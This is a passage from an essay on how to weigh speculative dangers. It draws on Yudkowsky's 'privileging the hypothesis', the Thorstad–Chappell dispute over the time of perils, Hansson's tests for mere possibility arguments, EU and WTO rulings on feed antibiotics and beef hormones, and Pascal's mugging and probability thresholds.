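Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that a country faces 10 such dangers or 300, and then finds that it had none of these disasters in the last hundred years. The historian's credence that there are 300 should fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent. History can therefore count against the claim that there are thousands of dangers, each as serious as the one in a particular warning.

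This quiet record, like any other, can't be used to judge the risks of technologies that nobody has built yet. It is also much weaker evidence if the dangers share a cause. If a single dam burst would cause all 300 disasters, and none could happen without it, the chance of a quiet century would be 99 percent.

An endless list of compatible dangers may not add up to much either. If the first has a 1 percent chance of happening and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the chance that at least one happens is just under 2 percent. We therefore can't judge the total danger from the length of the list. We need to know how quickly the probabilities fall, and that requires evidence about the dangers themselves.

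### Privileging the hypothesis

When there are many mutually exclusive possibilities, someone needs evidence before singling one out. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Privileging the Hypothesis*, illustrates this with a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. The police have no fingerprints and no witnesses. One detective suggests they consider whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it, since he could have. The detective hasn't accused Snodgrass, but Yudkowsky thinks that even asking the police to spend time on him is a mistake if the detective picked his name at random.

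His reason is that the police will probably look for evidence that confirms the idea. Suppose three detectives each name someone they hate, and Snodgrass is the only one of the three people named who has brown hair. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Snodgrass because they forgot about everyone the detectives didn't name. But if half the town has brown hair, the report only raises the probability that Snodgrass is the killer from one in a million to one in 500,000.

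Yudkowsky measures the missing evidence in bits. One bit is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, but only four more to make one of those ten more likely than not to hold it, so most of the evidence is needed just to reach a shortlist. In Largeville it would take about 20 bits to give Snodgrass an even chance of being guilty, and the detective singled him out with almost none of them.

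Experiments on imagination, such as Carroll's with the 1976 election, support part of this. A danger that people discuss only because it was in a popular film may seem to deserve a place on the shortlist.

Yudkowsky's rule seems too strict if it forbids thinking about a danger before there is evidence for it. People often find evidence by working out what a hypothesis implies and then checking. Police attention can ruin Snodgrass's life, but a physicist who spends an afternoon studying strangelets does no comparable harm. A better rule for dangers would let people investigate one they have no evidence for, as long as this takes little effort and nobody treats the investigation itself as evidence.

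Setting a starting probability is also much harder for a danger than for a suspect. The police can count the residents of Largeville and start each at one in a million. Nobody has a register of possible disasters, and we can lengthen any list of them by splitting one disaster into several. "A flood" becomes seven hypotheses if we add the day of the week, but this doesn't make a flood any less likely. To set fair starting probabilities, we have to compare dangers described in the same amount of detail.

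### The dispute between Thorstad and Chappell

At the end of 2025, the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell argued over whether an unproven claim deserves even a 1 percent probability. The claim was the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities, and Chappell is sympathetic to it.

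Preventing extinction is worth far more if the hypothesis is true. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries after surviving this one, compared with about 500,000 centuries if the risk fell by a factor of 100,000 after this century. Thorstad argued in a 2022 paper that the hypothesis was probably false, and that believing the present risk is high might therefore count against treating extinction prevention as overwhelmingly important.

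Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, replied that a view's being probably false is not enough reason to dismiss it. If we are 99 percent sure that the future will last five centuries and give a 1 percent chance to its lasting 500,000, its expected length is still about 5,000 centuries, almost all of it from the less likely view. Chappell thinks people go wrong when they choose the most plausible model and calculate as if it were certain.

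Rendall gives an everyday example of the same mistake. One adviser tells you that your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down each year, and another says 1 in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you are 60 percent confident in the first adviser and act only on that estimate, you will refuse the policy, because its expected value is $50. Weighting both estimates by your confidence in them gives $230, so the policy is worth buying.

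Chappell held that a 1 percent chance of very high stakes is enough unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. In a note, he also accepted that people may sincerely give a claim a vanishingly low credence, as he does with strangers' promises of astronomical rewards for a small payment.

Thorstad answered on 26 December with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He describes the gambit as a way of defending a claim that critics find implausible and badly supported. The defender offers no substantial new evidence, but gives the claim a modest probability, such as 1 percent, and relies on the high stakes to argue that even this probability matters. Thorstad quotes Chappell as an example.

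Thorstad compares the result to the many-gods objection and calls it the "naming game". If we can give the time of perils a probability of 1 percent without further argument, we can do the same for the "time of carols", a future in which someone ties everybody up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that future a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks we should call it implausible rather than invent a future full of Christmas cheer to balance it, and then compare the time of perils with its own rivals in the same way.

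Thorstad adds that most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because so many of them exclude each other. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that longtermists need also combines several claims. Risk has to be very high now, fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability of this combination near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

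Repeating the gambit also shrinks the expected benefit. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who calculates that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. If that calculation also depended on twelve further assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the figure would fall to 10,000 lives. Thorstad thinks longtermists might be able to use the gambit once, but probably not a dozen times.

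In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, with numbers meant only as illustrations for readers who roughly shared his priors, and had not been trying to persuade anyone who thought the time of perils had a negligible probability. He objected that Thorstad's 2022 paper treated "probably false" as if it settled the matter. As for the carols, he had already allowed for opposite possibilities, and he did not think this one was nearly as credible as the time of perils.

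Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He had not given a probability in the paper because he had not argued for one, and referees would have objected. Chappell answered that he had never asked for Thorstad's personal probability. He wanted the paper to make clear that the question was whether the probability was negligible.

Chappell seems right about the logic, and since he mentions vanishingly low credences, it is unfair to say that his main move was simply to assign probabilities. But Thorstad's reading had some basis, because the original post also says that the time of perils *should* affect our judgments of expected value. That is true only if it deserves more than a negligible credence, which the post does not argue for. Another commenter pointed out that expected value depends on all the possible outcomes, so one large term can't settle it until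 we know roughly what the others add up to. Chappell replied that people can't model every possibility and need rules of thumb.

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who has to provide the argument. Thorstad holds that a strong claim starts with a trivial probability and that its supporters must give reasons to raise that probability. Chappell objects that people differ over which claims are strong. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, such as his apparent belief that humans could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years.

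An example from a commenter on Chappell's original post shows how hard it is to tell who is overconfident. One person gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10 percent, and another gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second person sounds wildly overconfident when asked about the hypothesis itself, but the first sounds overconfident when asked how likely humanity is to die out in some distant century after surviving until then, because their answer has to be tiny.

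The commenter later withdrew the argument after noticing that the risk can fall slowly. Under Laplace's rule of succession, for example, the chance of disaster in the next century is 1 in 52 after 50 quiet centuries and 1 in 5,002 after 5,000. The chances of surviving at least one century, two centuries, three and so on are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Unlike 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, these have no limit to their sum, so the expected future is unlimited without any sudden drop in risk. This result depends on Laplace's prior, though, which people can reasonably reject.

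David Mathers, another participant in the forum thread, gave the most useful comparison of perils and carols, pointing out that the carols are much more specific. Extinction risk could rise and then fall in a great many ways, but there are few ways for everyone to end up listening to carols. He likened the difference to that between predicting cars on Mars in 2120 and predicting a crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol. He thought the most important difference was that people want to survive and will probably keep trying to reduce extinction risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. He was still far from sure that Thorstad was wrong to give the time of perils a very low probability.

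These points don't prove that the time of perils deserves a 1 percent probability. But they are reasons to rank it above the carols, and they are no weaker because we can imagine many other futures.

### Dangers with endless variants

The objection that we can imagine unlimited dangers gives us good reason to start with a low credence in any detailed danger that has no evidence behind it. Someone who wants others to act on a particular danger also has to explain why it deserves more attention than the others. If they can explain this, repeating that there are many other imaginable dangers doesn't answer their explanation.

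If we could dismiss a danger because each specific version of it is unlikely, we could dismiss pandemics. The next one could come from any of countless strains of influenza or coronavirus, or from a virus nobody has described, and it could start in any of thousands of towns. Suppose there are a million equally likely combinations of virus and town. It would be a mistake to single out one of them without evidence, since its chance of being the right one is only one in a million.

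But the police in Largeville do not doubt that there was a murder just because they have a million suspects. Similarly, there is evidence that some pandemic will come, even though it doesn't identify which one. Biologists know how viruses pass from animals to people, and influenza and coronaviruses have caused at least five pandemics since 1918. By Laplace's rule, that record suggests a chance of about 5 percent a year that another will begin. Splitting that 5 percent among a million variants does not reduce the total. Better ventilation, spare hospital beds and faster vaccine production would help against many of the variants, so a health ministry can prepare without guessing which one will come.

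## Tests that separate a serious possibility from an idle one

A health ministry can prepare for a pandemic because it has evidence that some pandemic will come. In Hansson's pistol example, a visitor to an arms factory has no evidence that the pistol in his hand is loaded, but he should still put it down.

A man holding a gun to his head should take seriously a warning that it could be loaded, partly because he would lose little by putting it down. Suppose he values his life at £2 million and the fun of pulling the trigger at £1. Pulling it is then a bad bet if the chance of a bullet is higher than 1 in 2 million, and nobody in the room can assure him that it is lower. But this can't be the only reason, because he would lose just as little by putting down a banana, and he shouldn't take seriously a warning that the banana could be loaded.

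The difference is that a pistol is made to fire bullets, and a pistol factory probably keeps ammunition for testing. The pistol only has to be loaded for pulling the trigger to kill him. Nobody has evidence about this particular pistol, but the warning relies on what people know about pistols in general.

Most speculative dangers fall somewhere between the pistol and the banana. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, or engineering on the scale of molecules, whose critics feared devices that nobody had built and that might never work. In such cases people may not know their options, the possible results or which experts to trust, so the usual methods of estimating risk are little help. He proposed two tests that people can still apply.

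### Opposite effects and other causes

A mere possibility argument against doing something has this form:

1. Act A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

Enthusiasts use the same form in reverse, arguing that people should do A because it can lead to something good.

The first test, of alternative effects, is to look for an opposite result, B′, that the same act might have. The argument fails if both of these are true:

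4. If people do A, B′ is not less plausible than B.
5. It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.

In Hansson's first version, the conclusion is that people should do A. He corrects this in a note for cases where B′ and B are equally urgent. The two possibilities then only cancel each other out, so the original argument gives no reason either way.

One of Hansson's examples is the fear that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack. The same robots could also spy, and if countries are less likely to fight when each can see what the other is doing, the robots might prevent a war. Someone who fears them could answer that terrorists could use them too, and a critic could reply that terrorists would find it harder to hide from them. Hansson leaves the dispute open, but both sides now rely on claims that people can investigate, for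 example by studying whether spy satellites made the Cold War safer.

The second test, of alternative causes, is to ask whether the harm is just as plausible if people don't do A. In its simplest form, the argument fails if this is true:

4. Without A, B is not less plausible than it is with A.

In the more general form, the harm that might happen without A can be different, as long as preventing it is at least as urgent. Manson's story about emission cuts leading to nuclear war fits this form because unchecked warming could also lead to war.

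Whether the argument about robots passes the second test depends on how we describe the harm. Armies can build small flying machines from ordinary motors and batteries, so the fear of attacks with them is no special reason to avoid nanotechnology. But if the fear is of machines too small to notice, ordinary parts may not be enough, and the argument passes.

Hansson's example for this test is the "nano divide", a gap between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who don't. Almost any useful technology, including whatever a government funded instead, could create such a gap, as sanitation and computers already have. The same test also rules out some promised benefits. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could remove salt from seawater cheaply, but unless someone outlines how it would do so, biotechnology might be just as likely to succeed. In that case, the promise is a reason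 to fund research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular.

The pistol warning passes both tests. It is hard to think of any benefit from pulling the trigger that is as plausible and as urgent as avoiding death, and the visitor is much less likely to be shot if he puts the pistol down.

### Whether the tests bring probability back in

The tests are meant for situations in which nobody can estimate probabilities, but they require judging whether one outcome is "not less plausible" than another, which looks like a comparison of probabilities.

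Hansson answers in a note that the condition holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if people can't tell which is more plausible. So nobody has to assign either outcome a degree of plausibility. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from bare possibilities when they have evidence that one outcome is more probable than the other.

This is a good answer as far as numbers are concerned. A traveller can tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, without knowing what either weighs. But if nobody understands either of two outcomes, one may be a thousand times more probable than the other even though we can't tell them apart. Treating them alike then means deciding to have the same credence in both, which is reasonable but is still a judgment about probability.

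The comparison is also too rough for many real choices. If B′ is somewhat less plausible than B but ten times as urgent, neither test gives a result, because the answer depends on how much less plausible B′ is. The tests therefore work best for dismissing arguments that have an equally good opposite argument. A possibility that passes them may still be very unlikely.

### From two tests to five steps

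In 2011 Hansson included the tests in a longer procedure for judging the effects of future technologies:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists examine them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious each one is by its novelty, whether its effects have any limit in space or time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
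5. Look for a course of action that people could defend afterwards, however things turn out.

The three marks in step 4 come from a paper he wrote in 1996. Suppose a farmer releases a foreign beetle to eat pests. The beetle is new to the region, can spread and breed indefinitely, and enters a web of interdependent species, so the plan has all three marks. If the farmer releases it only in a sealed greenhouse, any harm will probably stay there. The cosmic ray argument about colliders addresses the first mark, novelty, by showing that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years.

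Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. The people deciding imagine one possible future, look back from it, and ask whether they could defend their choice. They keep their present values and judge the choice by the information they had when they made it, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself make the choice wrong. They repeat this for other possible futures.

Hansson's 2005 paper mentions tiny devices that would carry a drug to the organ that needs it, but might prove toxic after many years. If doctors gave them to a million patients at once and they proved toxic, skipping a long trial would be hard to defend. If a government banned all research and the devices would have been safe, the ban would be hard to defend to patients who went without them. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would be easier to defend whether the devices proved toxic or safe. The two earlier tests compare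 only acting with not acting, so they could miss this option.

### Polywater, vaccines and mind reading

Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) uses several cases to show how people can dismiss idle possibilities. One is the 1969 scare about polywater, a supposed form of water that would convert all the ordinary water on Earth into more of itself. Its alleged properties were chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist.

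Polywater would have had all three marks of seriousness. It was new, its spread had no limit, and it would have disrupted every living system. The marks therefore indicate how bad and how poorly understood a danger would be, but not how likely it is. Without the scientific examination in step 2, the most extreme invented dangers would rank as the most serious.

Hansson's second case is the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. The claim comes from a 1998 article by Andrew Wakefield that relied on falsified data. Later studies found that autism is no more common among vaccinated people than among others, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Scientists can't prove with complete certainty that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in anyone. But they also can't completely rule out that riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries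 causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

Refusing the measles vaccine is also dangerous, unlike putting down a pistol. Measles occasionally leads to a fatal brain disease years after the infection, so parents who refuse the vaccine because of a bare possibility of harm expose their child to a known risk.

Hansson then turns to neuroethics, the study of moral questions raised by brain science. He thinks the field has spent too much effort on devices that read or control minds, because he knows of no credible proposal for a harmless device that could interact with more than a tiny part of the brain's activity. He would prefer more work on whether brain implants change patients' personalities. Surgeons already treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. Personality changes from it seem rare so far, but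 they are a well-known side effect of other brain operations, such as removing tumours, so there is a specific reason to look for them when doctors stimulate new areas.

His ranking of the two dangers was reasonable, but the gap between them has narrowed. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or silently told themselves. Training the system took about 16 hours of scanning per person, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. The system is far from complete mind reading, but questions about mental privacy are no longer idle.

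Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, two ethicists whom Hansson quotes, go much further and suggest treating most possible technologies "as reasonable until proven otherwise", because people once thought telephones and aeroplanes were impossible. Like the story of Rutherford and Szilard, their examples include only doubts that proved wrong.

Hansson also warns that precautions can outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s, countries around the world barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary because they could miss only recent infections, but he reports that many countries still had one in 2020.

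### Real and feigned doubt

Philosophers have a similar problem with doubt, since anyone can ask "but how do you know?" about anything. In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce criticised René Descartes's plan to begin philosophy by doubting everything. He thought people can't doubt at will, and that they give up an old belief because they have found a positive reason to question it. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he added that an inquiry needs "a real and living doubt" to start it, and that putting a sentence in the form of a question isn't enough.

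In *Other Minds* (1946), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines a man who says that there is a goldfinch in the garden, and that he can tell by its red head. Someone can fairly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, because this identifies a particular gap in his evidence, but they would need a special reason to object that the bird might be stuffed. For Austin, evidence is enough if it rules out the other possibilities "for present intents and purposes", even if it doesn't rule out everything.

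Austin's standard works well for many warnings. If someone says that a new bridge might collapse, an engineer can ask what they have in mind. The engineer can check for a weak joint or poor steel, but has nothing to inspect if the answer is "it just might."

Peirce's standard is less useful for dangers, because a doubt can be sincere without being justified. A parent may be terrified of a harmless vaccine, while the owner of a dangerous factory may feel no worry. A living doubt can start an inquiry, but its strength is not evidence of how dangerous something is.

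Austin's example also depends on past experience. Nearly all the birds people see in gardens are alive, so without a special reason to suspect otherwise, it is safe to assume that this one is too. A new technology has no such record. Someone may have no specific reason to doubt its safety only because they know too little about it, like a worker who handles asbestos and has never heard of mesothelioma.

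How much is enough also depends on the stakes, which Austin's phrase about present purposes allows for. A walker needs to rule out more of a mushroom's poisonous relatives before eating it than before photographing it. Similarly, having no special reason to think the pistol is loaded is not enough, because a mistake would be fatal.

### The ban on antibiotics in animal feed

Courts face the same question when a government bans a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The leading European rulings concern antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in very low doses to make the animals grow faster on less food. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that doctors could no longer rely on those or related drugs.

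Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin, largely because of a report by its veterinary laboratory. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the laboratory admitted in the report that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. In July 1998, the European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin was not an immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the data did not justify the ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as further evidence that resistance could spread to people, but the committee said the study added nothing new.

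That December, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives anyway. It left four others on the market. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban, as did Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned drugs. While the cases were pending, the court's president refused to suspend the ban, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health (Court of First Instance, 1999).

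Both companies lost in September 2002. According to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), they had argued that the Council was pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" and had acted out of political expediency. The court agreed that governments may not aim for zero risk, but found that the Council had not done so.

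The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) gives the same tests as the Pfizer judgment. Governments can act before anyone is harmed and without conclusive proof that a risk is real or serious, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. They can't rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

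The court let the authorities decide how much risk society should accept when the evidence for a risk fell between conjecture and proof. They could consider how severe the harm would be, whether it would last, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. These factors resemble Hansson's marks of seriousness, but the court applied them only to risks that already had some scientific support.

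Before acting, the authorities must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from experts who are competent, independent and open about their work. They may reject the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The judges explained that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Segnana agrees that when the science is uncertain, politicians should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

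Segnana reports that in Pfizer's case, the court relied on three scientific studies that linked virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people. It did not accept that the ban was unnecessary because infections in Denmark had so far been treated successfully, since resistance is practically irreversible and had appeared around the world. It was also unconvinced that new antibiotics would solve the problem, because doctors benefit from having a choice of several.

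These rulings largely followed a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under it, precaution applies when the science is insufficient or uncertain but there are signs of effects worse than the chosen level of protection allows. Measures should be proportionate to that level and consistent with those for similar risks. Governments should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, review measures as new data arrive, and be able to decide who must produce the missing evidence. Regular reviews might have ended the lifelong bans on blood donors sooner.

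### The beef hormones case

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had made a similar distinction four years before the antibiotics judgments, but in that case the EU lost. The EU prohibited farmers from using hormones to make cattle grow faster and banned imports of meat from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada challenged these restrictions for six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. Under a WTO agreement on food safety, governments can choose how much protection they want, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment.

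The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) notes that science can never establish with absolute certainty that a substance will never harm anyone. Because this "theoretical uncertainty" always remains, the Appellate Body held that it is not the kind of risk that governments have to assess. In Hansson's terms, this uncertainty fails the test of alternative causes because it applies equally to every other food.

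The Appellate Body was otherwise quite generous to cautious governments. It held that they don't have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size. A government acting in good faith may sometimes rely on a minority of qualified scientists, particularly when lives are at stake. Governments may also consider risks in the world where people "live and work and die", as well as those that show up in a laboratory. It therefore disagreed with an earlier panel that had refused to consider what might happen if farmers misused the hormones.

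But the EU's evidence did not meet even this standard. Most, if not all, of its studies concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Some studies showed that hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the small amounts left in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body called these studies relevant but not specific enough. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, but he did not base this on studies of hormone residues in meat. The EU had also pointed out the danger of misuse by farmers, but had not assessed it.

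There was almost no evidence on one of the synthetic hormones, melengestrol acetate. The EU argued that it mimics the natural hormone progesterone, which had been studied for cancer risk, but did not show how similar the two are or what residues in meat would do to people. The United States and Canada kept their own material on melengestrol acetate confidential. The EU still lost on this hormone, so the case also raises the question of who should have to produce evidence.

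### How evenly judges draw the line

The two courts drew the line between a supported risk and a conjecture in different places. The Appellate Body refused to infer a risk from melengestrol acetate from evidence about related hormones. The EU court let the Council ban bacitracin zinc without consulting the scientific committee about it, because research on other antibiotics of its class suggested a high risk that resistance would spread. The second inference had better evidence, but both cases depended on whether findings about a class apply to one of its members. A judge who wants evidence about the exact product will call a risk hypothetical when a judge who accepts evidence about related products would not.

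The Appellate Body examined whether the studies reasonably supported the ban, whereas the EU court looked only for obvious errors and abuses of power and did not choose between the rival scientific views. The court said that only exceptional circumstances could excuse acting without a proper opinion from the scientific committee, but Segnana notes that it excused the EU authorities in both cases. This leniency can also protect a government that does too little, because a court that looks only for obvious errors will rarely find one in a weak safety rule.

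The strongest complaint of inconsistency in the hormones case was about the EU's own rules. The panel noted that eggs and broccoli can contain more natural hormones than meat from treated cattle, yet the EU did not limit hormones in those foods. The Appellate Body thought the comparison absurd, because regulating hormones that occur naturally in food would require massive interference in people's lives. That interference is a good reason not to regulate them, but it does not show that the hormones in meat are more dangerous.

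The EU had less excuse for allowing carbadox and olaquindox, two drugs that farmers mixed into feed for piglets. Carbadox was known to cause cancer, and the experts advising the panel confirmed that it damages genes. The EU argued that these were antimicrobial drugs, not hormones, but that doesn't explain why it should tolerate one cancer risk and ban a less certain one. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the difference in treatment was unjustifiable, though it did not find that the EU had used it to discriminate against foreign meat.

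Such an inconsistency shows that at least one of two rules needs changing, but not which one. The EU could have allowed the hormones or banned the drugs for piglets. In December 1998 the Commission withdrew its approval of carbadox and olaquindox, and the EU kept its ban on the hormones.

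## Ranking speculative dangers when the numbers are weak

Several dangers may pass tests like Hansson's at the same time, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which to tackle first. The usual starting point is the expected value of acting:

benefit per pound = probability of the danger × harm if it happens × share of the risk removed ÷ cost

The share is relative, so cutting a risk from 10 percent to 8 percent removes a fifth of it. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a 20 percent reduction can also mean a cut of 20 percentage points, such as from 30 percent to 10 percent, which is a much bigger achievement.

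Here are three invented dangers over the next fifty years: an old dam may burst above a town, a wheat disease may cause a famine, and a microbe may escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic.

| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Share of risk removed | Cost of the measure | Expected lives saved per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam burst | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 50% | £10 million | 1 |
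| Wheat disease | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 20% | £5 million | 4 |
| Laboratory escape | 1 in 100,000 | 50 million | 10% | £20 million | 2.5 |

The laboratory escape has the highest expected death toll, at 500, compared with 100 for the wheat disease and 20 for the dam. But money does the most good against the wheat disease, because a cheap measure removes a substantial part of the risk, so the order of funding should differ from the order of expected deaths.

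Engineers know a lot about dams, so suppose the probability estimate for the dam could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The factor would be ten for the wheat disease and a hundred for the laboratory escape.

| Danger | Range of probability | Lives per £1 million at the low end | Lives per £1 million at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam burst | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wheat disease | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
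| Laboratory escape | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 | 250 |

The dam ranks first and the laboratory last on the low figures, and the order is reversed on the high figures. Someone who thinks the low, middle and high figures are equally likely should average them, which gives about 84 lives per £1 million for the laboratory, 15 for the wheat disease and 1 for the dam. Nearly all of the laboratory's average comes from its high figure, so it ranks first because people know so little about it.

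Published estimates can vary even more. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe, assuming that $250 billion would remove 1 percent of that risk. Their three ways of estimating the probability gave costs from about 13 cents to $1,600 for each future year of human life saved. Thorstad objects that they left out every other danger. People who escape a plague may still die in a nuclear war, so preventing the plague saves fewer future years. He calculates that if the total risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $625,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so the biological programme would cost less per year saved only under the highest of the three probability estimates, and only in part of that estimate's range.

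The harm can be as uncertain as the probability, especially if we count people not yet born. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay on charitable giving, estimates that asteroid surveys cost about $10,000 for each life they were expected to save, counting only people already alive. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, cited by Thorstad, included future lives and estimated 14 cents per life for surveys in the 1980s and 1990s.

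### Pascal's mugging

Under the formula, an enormous harm can make up for a tiny probability. According to Kosonen's Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Yudkowsky and others discussed the resulting problem informally in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it into a dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging" in 2009.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells the story. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the amount. He puts the chance that the man will pay at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Eventually the mugger claims to have magic powers and offers days of happiness instead of money. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the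 mugger can deliver, then a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days gives him an expected return of 100 happy days for his wallet.

Pascal's Wager promises an infinite reward, but the stakes in Yudkowsky's mugging are finite. The mugger threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he is given five dollars, so paying him is a kind of precaution.

Pascal could reply that he finds larger promises less believable. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he puts the chance of receiving *x* days at 1 in [1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)]. The expected gain is then always less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth the wallet. The mugger asks why his doubts should follow that formula rather than another, and Pascal has no independent reason for choosing it. There is some reason to doubt larger promises more, though, because a liar can name a large number as easily as a small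 one.

Hiller and Hasan's solution resembles the many-gods objection. Other strangers might reward Pascal as generously for keeping his wallet, and these possibilities cancel the mugger's offer. Barrett doubts that infinite rewards would always cancel exactly, an idea that *In Defence of Moderation* calls "suspiciously convenient". With stakes that large, any slight remaining difference would decide whether Pascal should hand over his wallet.

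A warning about a laboratory is not much like the mugger's offer, because inspectors can visit the laboratory and an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. The resemblance is closer when someone multiplies a tiny probability by the number of people who might ever live.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest defence against the mugger is a probability threshold, below which people treat a probability as zero. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities, and others later proposed figures for the threshold. The most recent is from Monton (2019), who argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who always follow expected value may end up "poor and on death's door". Kosonen gives the reasons behind most of these figures, and Thorstad's December 2025 post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, includes the mathematician Émile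 Borel's.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily chances of death at ages 47 and 37, which keeps nobody awake |
| Borel | 1 in 1 million | Negligible on a human scale |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Each person chooses a threshold, within reason |

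The highest figure is 200 billion times the lowest. Buffon would ignore the laboratory escape, at 1 in 100,000, but Condorcet would not. The measure against it removes only a tenth of the risk, so it lowers the probability of an epidemic by 1 in a million. If Condorcet applied his threshold to this reduction, he too would ignore the escape.

Even the smaller of these risks can deserve a simple precaution. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who mention that cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet.

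Whether a danger falls below a threshold also depends on how we describe it. Suppose we ignore any danger with a probability below one in a million. We would then take seriously a danger with a probability of four in a million. But if we split it into ten equally likely variants, such as an epidemic that starts in each of ten towns, each variant has a probability of 0.4 in a million. We would then ignore all ten, although the danger itself hasn't changed. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that no method of ignoring unlikely possibilities can avoid this problem.

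Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, shows the same fault with a game. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 to, say, ten million, and the player receives that many dollars. The average prize is about $5 million, and the player can lose at most one dollar. But each result has a probability of about one in ten million, so someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore every result and see no reason to play.

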